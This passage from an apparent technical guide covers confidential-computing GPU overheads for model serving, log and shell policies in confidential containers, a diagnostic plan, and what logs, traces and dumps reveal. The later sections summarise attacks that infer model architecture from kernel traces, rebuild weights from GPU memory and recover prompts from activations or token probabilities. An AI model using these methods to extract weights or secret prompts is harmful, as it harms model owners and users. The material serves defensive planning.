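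It is not clear why submissions take longer. Asad and Grunseid attribute the delay to the encrypted command channel to the GPU System Processor. But Gu and colleagues found that this processor communicates only with the kernel-mode part of the driver and mainly manages resources, while CUDA sends its work through other secure channels. Yang, Sonji and Jog point to extra calls from the VM to the hypervisor, some of which set up bounce buffers. Whichever explanation is right, the remedy is to make fewer submissions.

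#### What CUDA graphs save

CUDA graphs are the main way to reduce the number of kernel launches, but confidential computing does not account for all of the time they save. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) reports that graphs cut 3.05 milliseconds, or about 21%, from each step in a test on an ordinary H100. The paper warns against dividing that saving by the number of launches to estimate the time per launch, because graphs also remove work that PyTorch would otherwise repeat at every step.

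Comparing the gain from a fix in both modes shows how much of it is specific to confidential computing. In Asad and Grunseid's vLLM test, CUDA graphs made the model 7.2 times faster with confidential computing off and 9.3 times faster with it on, so most of the gain did not depend on the mode.

### Lost overlap between copying and computing

After each step, a language model server copies the new tokens from the GPU to the CPU. Normally this copy runs in the background while the CPU prepares the next step. In confidential mode, the copy blocks the CPU thread that requested it. If that thread also schedules the GPU's work, the GPU finishes one step and is then idle until the copy is complete. The tokens take up very little space, so the delay comes almost entirely from the waiting rather than from encryption.

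Asad and Grunseid saw this with an 8-billion-parameter model on the standard version of SGLang. At 64 simultaneous requests, throughput fell by 39%, while GPU utilization dropped from 74% to 57% and power from 687 to 543 watts. A different model, whose design prevents SGLang from overlapping steps in either mode, lost only 1.7% of its throughput at the same load, and its GPU utilization stayed at 83%.

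In confidential computing mode, a profiler can point to the wrong cause of a slowdown. *The Serialized Bridge*, by Hang Yin and Kevin Wang of Phala, another confidential computing company, describes such a case. They ran the PyTorch profiler, with the mode on and off, on a vLLM job that had lost 26% of its throughput. The profiler attributed 1,545 of the 1,561 extra milliseconds to 1,138 small copies to the GPU, which took 1,389 microseconds each on average, up from 32.

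The obvious fix, to stop allocating new memory for every copy, brought no improvement. Combining some of the copies saved only about a millisecond per step. Turning off vLLM's asynchronous scheduling, which tries to overlap one step with the next, helped much more. Throughput rose from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens per second, against 4,522 with confidential computing off. The copies were probably spending most of their time waiting for other transfers, since Yin and Wang estimate that setting up a copy takes about 330 microseconds, only a quarter of what the profiler recorded. A profiler attributes a wait to whichever call is blocked, so the slowest call in a profile may be slowed by a problem elsewhere.

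In confidential mode, turning off the overlap from asynchronous scheduling recovered 57% of the lost throughput on the B300 but made almost no difference on an H200.

A better fix is asynchronous readback, which moves the blocking copy to a separate CPU thread so that the scheduler can carry on. In Asad and Grunseid's test on one GPU, this cut the time per token from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, the same as with confidential computing off. Yin and Wang's version for vLLM gained less, raising throughput at 512 simultaneous requests from 5,026 to 5,518 tokens per second, against 6,020 with confidential computing off. That is about half of the lost throughput. The "up to 92%" recovery claimed in their abstract is the throughput with the patch as a share of the throughput with confidential computing off.

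### Traffic between GPUs

A model that is too large or too slow on one GPU often runs with tensor parallelism, which splits every layer across several GPUs. The GPUs must combine their partial results repeatedly within each step. Blackwell encrypts this traffic in confidential mode. Asad and Grunseid found that encryption reduced the bandwidth between B200s by 10% to 18% and increased the time for a small write between GPUs from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds.

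For small messages between GPUs, a fixed set-up delay may add more time than encryption. Verma and Drean measured an extra 10 to 15 microseconds per exchange on Blackwell and 9 to 13 on Hopper, which doesn't encrypt the links between GPUs. They attribute the delay to NVIDIA's firmware. Blackwell also loses multicast, which lets the switch between the GPUs add up their results, so some fast kernels fall back to slower versions.

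Splitting the model across fewer GPUs reduces the number of exchanges. When Asad and Grunseid served a model with 229 billion parameters on patched SGLang, confidential computing slowed it by about 3% on eight GPUs and 1.5% on four. In confidential mode, four GPUs were only about 3% slower than eight, so two four-GPU copies of the model would serve far more requests than one eight-GPU copy. The difference was larger when Verma and Drean tested another model on unpatched vLLM. With a single request, the eight-way split kept 46% of its normal throughput and the four-way split kept 59%.

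Answer length matters too, because processing a prompt requires much larger exchanges than generating a token. With 1,024-token prompts, the loss on eight GPUs was 14.4% for 256-token answers and 1% to 5% for 2,048-token answers. An evaluation with long questions and one-word answers will therefore slow down more than one with essay-length answers.

For mixture-of-experts models, an alternative is to place different experts on different GPUs without splitting the attention layers. In one test of this set-up, the loss fell from 11.1% to 1.9% as prompts grew from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, while in a test with split attention layers it rose from 9.0% to 14.5%. The tests used different models and different numbers of GPUs, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from splitting the attention layers.

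### What utilization and power suggest

GPU utilization is the share of time when at least one kernel is running. A kernel waiting for data from another GPU still counts as running, so a GPU with high utilization may be getting little done. Power draw helps distinguish useful work from waiting.

| Utilization | Power | Other signs | Likely cause | First remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | Lower | The loss persists as the batch grows | Lost overlap between copying and computing | Asynchronous readback |
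| Lower | Probably lower | The loss shrinks as the batch grows; CUDA graphs are off or split into many pieces | Too many kernel submissions | Fuller CUDA graphs |
| Same or higher, with lower throughput | No clear pattern | The job uses several GPUs; short answers suffer most | Encrypted traffic between GPUs | Less tensor parallelism |
| 100%, with lower throughput | Higher | Several programs used the GPU earlier | Stale GPU state | Reboot |
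| Probably high | Probably low | Steps suddenly take much longer once GPU memory is full | Managed memory | A smaller batch |

Asad and Grunseid observed the patterns for lost overlap, traffic between GPUs and stale state. The rows for kernel submissions and managed memory are inferences from how those overheads arise.

"Lower" and "higher" are relative to the same job in CC-Off. A utilization reading of 57% means little by itself, since some healthy jobs run at that level. Without a comparison machine, the researcher can still change one setting in production mode and see whether utilization and throughput rise together.

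#### Overloaded servers

An overloaded server can make confidential computing look much slower than it is. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, sent a 7-billion-parameter model 10 requests per second. The first token took 280 seconds on average with confidential computing off and 341 seconds with it on. Their figures imply answers of about 1,000 tokens each, so the server completed only about 1.5 requests per second even with confidential computing off, and requests spent nearly all of the wait in the queue.

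In another test, a larger model reached its limit at about 32 simultaneous requests with confidential computing on and about 40 with it off. At 32 requests, the median time to the first token was 20.8 seconds with it on and 2.9 seconds with it off. At 40 and 50 requests, the difference was under 10%.

Wang and colleagues write that they can't identify which part of the system caused the slowdown, because they did no low-level profiling. Utilization and power readings, which are available in production mode, might have narrowed down the cause.

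### Order of checks

1. *Make a fair comparison.* Reboot, turn off every profiler, and run the job several times in production mode and in CC-Off with the same software and load. Stand-in weights will do if the real ones can't leave production. Repeat the test at half the load. If the difference mostly disappears, the server was probably overloaded.

2. *Find the slow stage.* Time the loading of the model, the first token and the later tokens separately. If only loading is slow, the cause is bulk copying. *The Serialized Bridge* reports that a 120-billion-parameter model took 287 seconds to load with vLLM's default loader and 57 seconds with eight threads. A custom loader that copied through several CUDA contexts took 8.4 seconds.

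3. *Record utilization and power* during steady running, for example with `nvidia-smi --query-gpu=utilization.gpu,power.draw --format=csv -l 1`. Compare the readings with the table. At 100% utilization with unusually high power, reboot and measure again before changing anything else.

4. *If utilization is low, check that CUDA graphs are on.* In the synthetic test, putting the whole step into one graph cut the slowdown from 2.41 times to 1.04 times. Verma and Drean found that running vLLM without graphs added 25 to 35 percentage points to the overhead.

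5. *If utilization is still low, restore the overlap.* Use a version of the serving program with asynchronous readback, which Asad and Grunseid found could remove the whole loss on one GPU. If there is none for vLLM, try `--no-async-scheduling`, and keep it only if throughput rises.

6. *If utilization is high and the job uses several GPUs, halve the tensor parallelism,* provided that the model still fits. The gain may be 1 or 2 percentage points on a well-tuned server and more than 10 on an untuned one with few requests.

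7. *Look for repeated copying.* Some servers move old cache entries to CPU memory and fetch them back later. On a B300, this raised the time to the first token from 405 to 935 milliseconds, and synchronous scheduling brought it back to 413. Also check for managed memory, including the kind that the driver substitutes for pinned memory.

8. *Try turning off speculative decoding,* in which the server guesses several tokens ahead and then checks them together. Verma and Drean found that it raised the overhead on one Blackwell GPU from between 21% and 26% to about 70%. It may still be worth using if it makes the job faster overall.

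9. *Measure again with every tool off,* and undo any change that did not help.

Interpretability research often can't follow step 4, because code that reads a model's activations usually has to run between kernels, which a CUDA graph doesn't allow. Pour Demain's audit of GLM-5.1 was one such case, with an overhead of 33% to 38% on eight H200s, according to Tinfoil (2026). Larger batches would spread the submission time over more tokens. Gathering the activations on the GPU and copying them out in one block should also help, because each copy takes time to set up.

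### How much slowdown is normal

NVIDIA reports some of the lowest slowdowns from confidential computing mode. Its *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* (2026) tested a 397-billion-parameter model on B300 GPUs at seven load levels and two prompt lengths. Throughput fell by 1.0% to 7.5%, with an average loss of 3.9%. Only two of the 14 results reached the 98% of normal performance claimed in the subtitle.

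NVIDIA attributes the overhead to slow work submission and slow copying to the GPU, but its results suggest a third cause. If slow submission were the main cause, the overhead should shrink as more requests share each step. With short prompts, it instead grew from 2.0% at four simultaneous requests to 7.5% at 128, then fell to 4.6% at 256. Asad and Grunseid saw a similar rise on eight B200s and attributed it to traffic between GPUs. The same explanation is plausible for NVIDIA's results, because the model it tested needs at least two B300s for its weights alone.

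The results also leave out the time to first token, although NVIDIA lists it among the measurements it collected. Slow exchanges during prompt processing would be easiest to see in that measurement.

| Source | GPUs | Software | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | B300s | Patched SGLang | 1.0–7.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | Patched SGLang | About 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Standard SGLang, with overlap | 34–39% |
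| *The Serialized Bridge* | One B300 | vLLM, generating text under heavy load | 13–28% |
| Verma and Drean | Eight B300s | vLLM | 30–57% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Not stated | 15–17% |

The models and loads differ, so readers can't use the table to rank the GPUs. It does suggest that the serving software matters more than the hardware, as the same B200 machine produced losses of both 3% and 39%. Wang and colleagues report drops of 17.7% and 21.1%, but they divide by the slower speed. Dividing by normal speed, as in the other rows, gives losses of 15.0% and 17.5%.

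The range of slowdowns is different for training. Asad and Grunseid found that training steps took 11% to 13% longer on eight B200s at 16-bit precision, and 24% longer for a model trained at 8-bit precision. Verma and Drean found that throughput fell by 18% to 21% when they trained all of a model's weights, and by 30% to 32% with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. LoRA does less computing per step but needs much of the same coordination.

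On a patched server, a performance loss above about 10% is worth investigating unless the answers are very short. On an unpatched server, a 30% loss is common, and updating the software is likely to help more than profiling.

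## Getting logs out of a production environment

Ordinary container software passes a program's printed messages to the host in plain text, even when the program runs in a confidential VM. The model owner and the researcher therefore need to decide before launch which messages may leave the VM, in what form, and who can read them.

### The path of a log line

Suppose a program running in a Kubernetes pod prints "illegal address at item 212". Kubernetes is the usual software for managing containers across many machines, and a pod is a group of containers that run together. Kata Containers gives each pod its own VM. Inside the VM, a small program called the Kata agent carries out requests from the host and checks each one against a policy.

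1. The program writes the line to standard output or standard error, the two streams for printed messages. The line is still in the VM's encrypted memory.

2. The container runtime, which manages containers from the host, asks the agent for the output. If the policy forbids this, the request fails with a "blocked by policy" error, as described in Microsoft's *Security policy for Confidential Containers on Azure Kubernetes Service*. If the policy allows it, the host operator can read the line from this point on.

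3. The runtime normally saves the line to a file on the host, and a collector copies it to a log store.

4. Someone outside reads it with `kubectl logs` or searches the store. Encrypting the connection to the store keeps out eavesdroppers on the network, but the host operator already has the text.

To keep a log line secret from the host operator, the program can encrypt it before printing it, or send it over an encrypted connection that ends outside the host. The operator can still delay or delete the message and see its size and timing.

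Logs can also leave the VM through its console. In Red Hat's example for GPU pods, the start-up options send the OS kernel's messages to two virtual consoles and turn on debug-level logging. The hypervisor normally provides these consoles, so the host operator could read driver errors there even if the policy blocks container logs. The same example includes the start-up options when it calculates reference values for attestation, so a verifier can reject an image that has them.

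Blocking a program's output can also stall the program. A Linux pipe normally holds 64 KB, and a program that writes to a full pipe waits until something reads from it. Running a test program that prints 1 MB shows whether the runtime handles blocked output properly.

### Log and shell policies

#### Confidential Containers

Confidential Containers, an open-source project, uses the Kata agent's policy to control access. Four kinds of request matter most for diagnostics:

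| Request | What the host can do if the policy allows it |
|---|---|
| `ReadStreamRequest` | Read the program's output |
| `ExecProcessRequest` | Run a command in the container, such as a shell |
| `WriteStreamRequest` | Send typed input to the program or shell |
| `SetPolicyRequest` | Replace the policy |

Default access to logs and shells depends on the product. In Contrast, a product for running confidential containers, logs are readable by default but shells are restricted. Edgeless Systems' *Advanced debugging* explains that opening a shell requires changes to both the policy and the pod, and warns against doing so with sensitive data. If the policy allows commands but not `WriteStreamRequest`, the shell prompt appears but typed input has no effect.

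OpenShift, Red Hat's version of Kubernetes, has had a more permissive default. Red Hat's *Chapter 3. Configure* tells users to replace it in production and, at a minimum, to disable `ExecProcessRequest`, because a cluster administrator could otherwise run commands in the pod and read its data. Disabling only that request does not block logs. Red Hat's *Update kata-agent policy docs for CoCo* recommends a base policy that also disables `ReadStreamRequest` and `SetPolicyRequest`.

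The policy is worth testing as well as reading. Red Hat's bug report *OSC 1.9.0* describes a default policy for confidential containers that did not work in that release.

#### Azure confidential containers

On Azure, a command-line tool generates the policy. Microsoft's *az confcom* lists `--enable-stdio`, which lets output leave the container, and `--disable-stdio`, which removes the container's access to the standard input and output streams. It does not state the default, so it is safer to set one explicitly. A third option, `--debug-mode`, allows a shell, program output, stack traces and runtime logging, so `--enable-stdio` is the better choice for a team that needs only error messages.

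#### Google Confidential Space

Confidential Space is a Google Cloud service that runs an approved container on sensitive data. The workload author builds the container and the workload operator launches it. Output leaves the VM only if both allow it.

The operator's setting, `tee-container-log-redirect`, is off by default. According to Google Cloud's *Workload metadata variables*, it can send output to Google's logging service, the serial console or both. The image author's setting, `log_redirect`, takes precedence. According to Google Cloud's *Launch policies*, it can be `debugonly` (the default), `always` or `never`. An operator who turns on logging for a production image gets no logs unless the image author has chosen `always`.

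A separate setting with the same three values controls monitoring of the program's memory use. An author could block all text but allow memory monitoring, which would help diagnose a shortage of VM memory.

The debug image runs an SSH server and keeps the VM running after the program ends, while the production image stops the VM. If the program fails, Google Cloud gives the operator only the message "workload finished with a non-zero return code". Any further detail has to be sent out of the VM before it stops.

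#### Apple Private Cloud Compute

Private Cloud Compute runs AI requests from Apple devices, so outside researchers cannot rent it for their own jobs. They can still copy its logging design. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* (2024) describes servers with no remote shell, interactive debugger or general-purpose logging. Only predefined, structured records that Apple has audited can leave a server. Apple was concerned that engineers might accidentally copy user data while fixing an outage, or that a software update might add a log message containing it.

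Apple has published the source code of `splunkloggingd`, the program that filters the outgoing records. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* also describes a version of the server software that researchers can modify and debug on a Mac with demonstration models, so debugging takes place on a copy that holds no user data. But a server's disk gets new encryption keys at every reboot, so crash evidence saved there is lost.

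In June 2026, Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to NVIDIA GPUs in Google's cloud. Apple kept the ban on privileged access, but its announcement, *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, says the full protections would arrive gradually during a summer preview. It does not describe how logging works on the new machines.

#### Gaps in other filtered systems

Even with core dumps turned off, user data can leak through other debugging output. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025), a review for the security company NCC Group, examined Google's Private AI Compute, which runs on Google's own AI chips. Google had turned off core dumps, and when its staff deliberately crashed three programs during a screen share, none produced a dump. But the tool for investigating crashes still displayed standard error, which could have contained user data.

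Google replied that it already redacts those messages by removing any text that is not a fixed part of the source code. For example, `Cannot parse: my salary is 50,000` would become `Cannot parse:`. The reviewers relied on Google's assurance that private data never reaches standard error.

An allowlist, which blocks everything except approved fields, is easier to check. Google's *Observability* describes one for Encrypted Zone, a system for running untrusted code on private data. Programs in it can export only metrics with approved names, and each field can take only a limited set of values. In the developer preview, however, standard output and standard error bypass this filter. Google plans to block them in production or require a visible emergency-access event before anyone can read them.

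### What attestation shows, and which systems run GPUs

| System | What a verifier can check | GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential Containers | The agent's policy and any debug setting | H100, H200, B200, B300 and RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell in NVIDIA's design |
| Azure confidential containers | The policy, including its output and shell rules | No documented GPU support |
| Confidential Space | Production or debug image, and the container with the author's settings | Google Cloud offers protected NVIDIA GPUs; confirm support in Confidential Space |
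| Private Cloud Compute | The exact software release | Apple's own chips, and NVIDIA Blackwell in Google's cloud |

In Confidential Containers, the policy is part of initdata, a settings file that the VM receives at launch. Edgeless Systems explains that the host puts a hash of this file in a field of the CPU's attestation report, and software in the VM checks that the file matches the hash. If the host operator substitutes a policy that allows shells, the hash changes and a key server can refuse to release the weights. Red Hat's attestation token also includes the contents of initdata, so a verifier can read the policy itself.

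A verifier has to check the labels on a Confidential Space image, because production images carry labels such as `STABLE` that debug images lack, according to Google Cloud's *Confidential Space images*. NCC Group (2025) warned that an access rule without this check could let a debug image reach protected resources on Amazon's cloud.

Attestation does not cover the log collector, the log store or how long the operator keeps copies. Under Contrast's policy, the host can also leave out a whole container or an environment variable that was there when the user generated the policy. A job that depends on a separate container to encrypt its logs should therefore not start without it. Verbose logging should also be off by default, because the host could remove a variable that turns it off.

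### GPU health data and driver messages

The host operator gets much less GPU health data than on an ordinary server. NVIDIA advises against installing the GPU driver on the host, and without it `nvidia-smi` cannot report temperature, memory use or errors there. The server's management controller can still check whether the card is healthy, as Nertney and Mandakolathur explained. NVIDIA has not published a full list of the readings that check uses.

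Kubernetes records which GPUs a host has, what they support and which pod is using them. The operator also sees when the pod starts, stops and restarts. The server's sensors presumably still show total power use and fan speed, which would suggest how busy the GPUs are.

The driver's messages, such as Xid errors, go to the VM's kernel log. NVIDIA has not documented everything that the driver and firmware log in production mode. A team can test a particular version by triggering known faults and recording which messages appear.

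A program in a container may be unable to read the driver's messages. In Red Hat's design, the driver is part of the VM's start-up system, outside the container, and Linux may restrict access to the OS kernel log. If `dmesg` fails inside the container, another approved program in the VM has to collect the messages.

### A diagnostic plan to agree before launch

The plan below uses two kinds of report: short event codes for routine monitoring, and encrypted details for serious failures.

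1. *Define fixed event codes.* Each record could contain one of 32 events, one of eight stages, one of 16 levels of free GPU memory and an item number up to 1,023. These fields take 5, 3, 4 and 10 bits, or 22 in total. With a limit of 200 records, the fields can carry at most 550 bytes per job, so even a dishonest program could not use them to export much of a model. Such a program could also encode data in the delays between records. Sending them once a minute limits this, and if the VM disappears, at most the last minute of records is lost.

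2. *Send everything through one small program.* Both parties review this reporter, which rejects any record that does not fit the format. Other programs write their output to a private file inside the VM. The reporter should run as a separate process so that it still works if the main program crashes. It also needs its own way out. The `ReadStreamRequest` setting shown by Edgeless Systems and Red Hat is simply on or off, so turning it off would block event codes printed to standard output as well as error messages.

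3. *Encrypt the details for a named recipient.* Model-related details, such as kernel names and array sizes, go to the model owner. Prompts and research code go to the researcher. The image that both parties attest should contain each recipient's public key, because the host operator could otherwise substitute another key. The reporter should sign and number each report so that recipients can detect forged or missing ones. It should also pad reports to a fixed size, since Anderson and colleagues point out that the length of an encrypted message reveals the length of its contents.

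4. *Set a size limit.* A program that writes 2,000 bytes of debug text per request at 50 requests per second produces 8.64 GB a day. This can cause a new failure if the container's files are held in VM memory. Microsoft's *Confidential Containers (preview) with Azure Kubernetes Service (AKS)* warns that log files can fill that memory and crash the pod. With a limit of 10 MB, the reporter could keep the first 2 MB of error messages and the latest 8 MB, because the first error is usually the most useful and would otherwise be overwritten.

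5. *Set a retention period.* Thirty days may be enough to investigate a failure. The host operator might keep copies of the encrypted reports, so the recipient should use a new key pair for each job and destroy the private key when the period ends. Any copies then become unreadable.

6. *Agree how the model owner will investigate.* The plan should name an engineer, a response time and the kinds of answer the engineer may give, such as "input too long", "fault in the serving code" or "hardware fault". The owner can run a test on its own machine with the real weights and full debugging tools. The researcher supplies a harmless prompt that causes the same failure, so the owner does not need to see the secret one.

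7. *Rehearse with stand-in weights.* Put a distinctive phrase in a test prompt, trigger each kind of failure, and ask the host operator to search every log and console for the phrase. The operator should also try to read the pod's logs and open a shell. Both attempts should fail if the policy forbids them.

The plan may need two approved configurations, one for normal runs and one for diagnosis. The diagnostic configuration could force synchronous kernel launches, for example. If both parties approve it in advance, the researcher can use it after a failure without waiting for another review.

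### A failed job, from event code to fix

Suppose a researcher runs 400 secret prompts through a proprietary mixture-of-experts model. The job stops after 41 minutes, and the researcher has these records:

| Minute | Event | Stage | Item | Free GPU memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Job started | Start-up | 0 | Level 16 of 16 |
| 6 | Weights loaded | Loading | 0 | Level 2 of 16 |
| 41 | Illegal memory access | Generating | 212 | Level 2 of 16 |
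| 42 | Encrypted report sent | Shutdown | 212 | Unavailable |

A memory shortage is unlikely, because free memory had not fallen since loading, though the GPU was nearly full, and the event code is for an illegal access rather than a failed allocation. The researcher restarts the job in the diagnostic configuration. Item 212 fails again, while items 213 to 400 finish. Item 212's prompt works with random stand-in weights, so the fault seems to depend on how the real model handles that prompt.

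The researcher asks the model owner to investigate. The owner's engineer decrypts the model-related report, which contains an Xid 31 error and the name of the failed kernel but no prompt text. The kernel sends tokens to the model's experts, and its buffer has room for 512 tokens per expert. The engineer suspects one expert received more than that.

To test this without revealing item 212, the researcher writes a harmless prompt of the same length and style, which also fails in production. The engineer runs that prompt on the owner's own GPU in CC-Off mode with Compute Sanitizer, which finds the kernel writing past the end of its buffer when one expert had received 640 tokens.

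The engineer fixes the kernel and sends the researcher one of the agreed answers, "fault in the serving code". The engineer also warns the researcher that earlier results may be wrong, even for items that finished normally, because a smaller overflow could have overwritten other data without causing a crash.

The fix changes the software's attestation measurements. Both parties review the new version, test it with the harmless prompt and update the key server's list of approved software. The researcher then runs all 400 prompts again.

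If the harmless prompt had not reproduced the fault, the researcher would have had to either show item 212 to the owner or leave it out. Leaving it out would keep the prompt secret, but the researcher should then disclose the omission in the published results, because prompts that crash a model may differ systematically from those that don't.

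## What logs, traces and dumps reveal

Whether a diagnostic file is safe to release depends on who receives it. The model owner already knows the model's layer sizes, but the researcher and the host operator may have no right to see them. Only the researcher should see the prompts. The researcher's method, such as the order of the tests or the code that reads activations, must mainly be kept from the model owner, who could use it to prepare the model for the test.

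The table assumes that the program is honest and that nobody has filtered its output.

| Output | Weights | Architecture | Prompts | Researcher's method | Recipient who makes it matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error codes | Nothing | The type of operation that failed | Which item failed, but no text | Number of items and stages | Model owner, if the codes show which tests cause trouble |
| Text logs | Rarely anything | Often layer names and array sizes | Often fragments, in error messages | Often file names and settings | Host operator, who can often read them by default |
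| Allocator snapshots | Nothing | The size of each allocation | Approximate length | The code that requested memory | Researcher for architecture, model owner for method |
| Kernel traces | Nothing | Depth, shapes and number formats | Approximate length | Any kernels the researcher added | Researcher and host operator for architecture, model owner for method |
| Timing series | Nothing | Approximate size | Length, and sometimes topic | Number and pacing of requests | Host operator |
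| Activations or token probabilities | Possibly the final layer | Layer width | Often the full text | Which layers the researcher studied | Model owner, who can run the model to decode them |
| Core dump without memory | Possibly fragments | Kernel names and launch sizes | Possibly fragments | The researcher's kernel, if it failed | Host operator and researcher |
| Full core dump | All weights on that GPU | Nearly everything | Any prompt still in the cache | Research code and data on the GPU | Anyone |

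### Reading a model's depth from a trace

The synthetic program that Asad and Grunseid used to measure launch times also shows how a trace discloses a model's architecture. It imitates a model with 36 layers, each with five matrix multiplications. One more multiplication at the end turns the last layer's output into a score for every possible next token, so one step takes 36 × 5 + 1 = 181 launches.

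Someone who knows nothing about the model can count its layers from a trace of this step. If each distinct kernel is given a letter, the trace reads ABCDE 36 times, once per layer, followed by a single F. The number of launches alone would not show this, because the 180 launches before the F could also be 30 groups of six or 45 groups of four. A real model also launches attention and normalization kernels, which make each group longer, but the groups still repeat.

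The trace may also reveal the model's size. *VortexSynth* (2026) describes a method for rebuilding a program's slowest kernels as standalone benchmarks. The method takes tensor shapes and number formats from a PyTorch profile, and the number and size of thread blocks from the profiler. If the shapes show that this model is 4,096 numbers wide, a common rule of thumb (12 × layers × width²) gives about 7.2 billion parameters.

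Stand-in weights do not hide any of this. Putting the whole step into one CUDA graph hides the pattern from a tool that monitors only the CPU, because the tool then records one submission instead of 181. A GPU trace can still list the kernels inside the graph.

Removing the order of the kernels is not enough either, because a summary showing that kernels A to E ran 36 times each and F ran once leads to the same conclusion. *InferNet* (Anwar, Weiss and colleagues, 2023) tested how much such summaries disclose by running 90 public models on two kinds of GPU and recording only totals and averages for each kernel. In the main test, on 60 of the models, the best classifier identified the right model every time. Several of the classifiers needed only three numbers about two kernels.

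Accuracy fell to about 75% at best when the researchers trained the classifier on one kind of GPU and tested it on the other. The classifier also chose from a list of 90 models it had already seen, 80 of them vision models. It could not identify an unreleased model, though a summary might still show which known family the model resembles. An older approach does not need such a list. *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints* (2019) trained a classifier on 8,500 randomly generated networks, then used it to work out the sequence of layers in well-known vision models from features of their kernels.

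Response times disclose much less than a trace, which gives a model's exact depth from a single step. Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, estimated the architecture of 32 open models using only the probability of each generated token and the time to the first token. Their estimates of width were off by 23% on average. For models with more than three billion parameters, average errors in depth and parameter count reached about 53%. The attack needed more than 200 billion tokens per model, which a provider would probably notice.

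### What a size limit protects

Suppose the parties let a job export at most 1 MB of logs a day. A 70-billion-parameter model has 140 GB of weights, so copying them out through the logs would take 140,000 days, or about 380 years. A full memory dump from a B200 could contain all the weights in one file.

The limit has to apply to the combined exports of all the machines that run the model. The weights would take up only 35 GB if compressed to four bits each, and 100 machines sending out 1 MB a day each could export that much in under a year.

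Many secrets are far smaller than a model:

| Secret | Size | Days of logs at 1 MB a day |
|---|---|---|
| A 256-bit encryption key | 32 bytes | 0.00003 |
| 400 test prompts of 2,000 characters | 0.8 MB | 0.8 |
| A small adapter | 9.4 MB | 9.4 |
| The full model | 140 GB | 140,000 |

The adapter is a set of added weights, like those trained with LoRA. It has two thin matrices of 4,096 × 8 numbers for each of two weight matrices in all 36 layers. It may contain most of what a company paid to develop for a particular task.

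The key that decrypts the weights matters most, because the host operator can copy the encrypted weight files as they arrive. A leak of the 32-byte key can then expose all 140 GB. The event codes in the earlier diagnostic plan could carry 550 bytes per job, which is enough for 17 such keys. A size limit therefore protects large models from slow theft, but protecting small secrets depends on what the program can write.

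Turning raw memory back into a model takes some work, but too little to rely on as protection. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) captured the memory of GPUs without help from the program using them, then grouped neighbouring blocks and tried different orders until the result reproduced a known answer. This rebuilt models of up to 11 GB in about eight hours, assuming the attacker knew the architecture. A core dump should be easier to use because it records the program's memory addresses, which give the order of the blocks. For the same reason, *CloakLM*'s defence, which scatters the weights around the GPU's memory, would not help against a core dump.

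### The Storm-0558 crash dump

The theft of a Microsoft signing key is the best-known warning about crash dumps, although nobody has shown that the thieves got the key from a dump. In May and June 2023, a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 and believes to be based in China used the key to forge login tokens. The group got into email accounts at 22 organisations, including the US State Department, and 503 related personal accounts.

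In September 2023, Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) gave this explanation:

1. In April 2021, a system that signed logins crashed and produced a dump.
2. Microsoft's software removes secrets from dumps, but a race condition (a bug that depends on the timing of events) left the key in.
3. Staff moved the dump from an isolated network to a debugging environment on the corporate network, which was connected to the internet. A scan for credentials missed the key.
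4. Storm-0558 took over the account of an engineer who had access to that environment.

Microsoft called this the most probable explanation. It had no logs of the theft itself because of its retention policies.

In March 2024, Microsoft corrected several of these points. It had not found any dump that contained the key. The race condition affected whether a dump could leave the signing environment, not whether the dump contained the key. Microsoft had allowed dumps to be moved out in the past, but this was not standard practice, and it now prohibits it. Its leading theory was still that the key left the signing environment through operational errors and that the group then found it in a debugging environment.

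The Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB), a US government panel, was more critical. According to its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), Microsoft investigated 46 theories, including theft by an insider and an attack with a quantum computer, and still did not know how the group got the key. Microsoft told the board in November 2023 that, soon after publishing its account, it had realised the account was wrong. It did not correct the account publicly until four months later.

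The case is therefore weak evidence that dumps leak keys in practice. It is better evidence that automatic removal of secrets is hard to rely on, since Microsoft had both redaction and scanning and still could not rule out a leak. It also shows why it is useful to keep access records longer than dumps. More than two years passed between the 2021 crash and the discovery of the intrusion, so a 30-day record of who had opened or copied the dump would have been gone by then. A team could delete a dump after 30 days but keep the access record, which contains no weights or prompts, for several years.

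### Prompts hidden in numbers

A dump or debug message that contains no text can still disclose a prompt. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that in the usual type of language model, different prompts almost always produce different activations. Someone who has the model and the saved activations can therefore recover the prompt one token at a time. They try possible first tokens until one produces the saved activations for that position, then keep it and move on to the second.

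*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) used a different search on the last-layer activations of GPT-2, a small older model. The search recovered 66.9% of 10-token prompts exactly, and 97.5% when it considered more candidates.

The key-value cache is just as sensitive. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) cites earlier work in which the cache of a single layer was enough to recover the prompt. Scrambling the cache may not protect the prompt. *When Shuffling Fails* (2026) describes an attack on KV-Cloak, a tool that disguises cache entries. Across 3,000 prompts of 32 to 767 tokens, the attack recovered all the tokens, though not their order. The attacker first had to calibrate the method on known text protected with the same secret settings.

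Logged token probabilities can also expose a prompt. Nazir and Finlayson (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, used the probabilities from several steps of an answer to recover hidden prompts. In one test, their method raised the share of prompts recovered exactly from 17% to 60%. These probabilities are sensitive for the model owner too. Ellis and colleagues point out that earlier attacks used a model's output scores to recover its width and, up to a rotation, the weights of its final layer.

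Sending activations to the model owner for debugging can expose prompts, because the owner has the weights and is the party best able to reconstruct prompts from activations. The researcher may not be allowed to have the activations either, because they reveal the width of each layer. If neither party can receive the activations, a program inside the VM can examine them and export only a summary. For example, knowing the first layer that produced an infinite value may be enough to diagnose numerical overflow.

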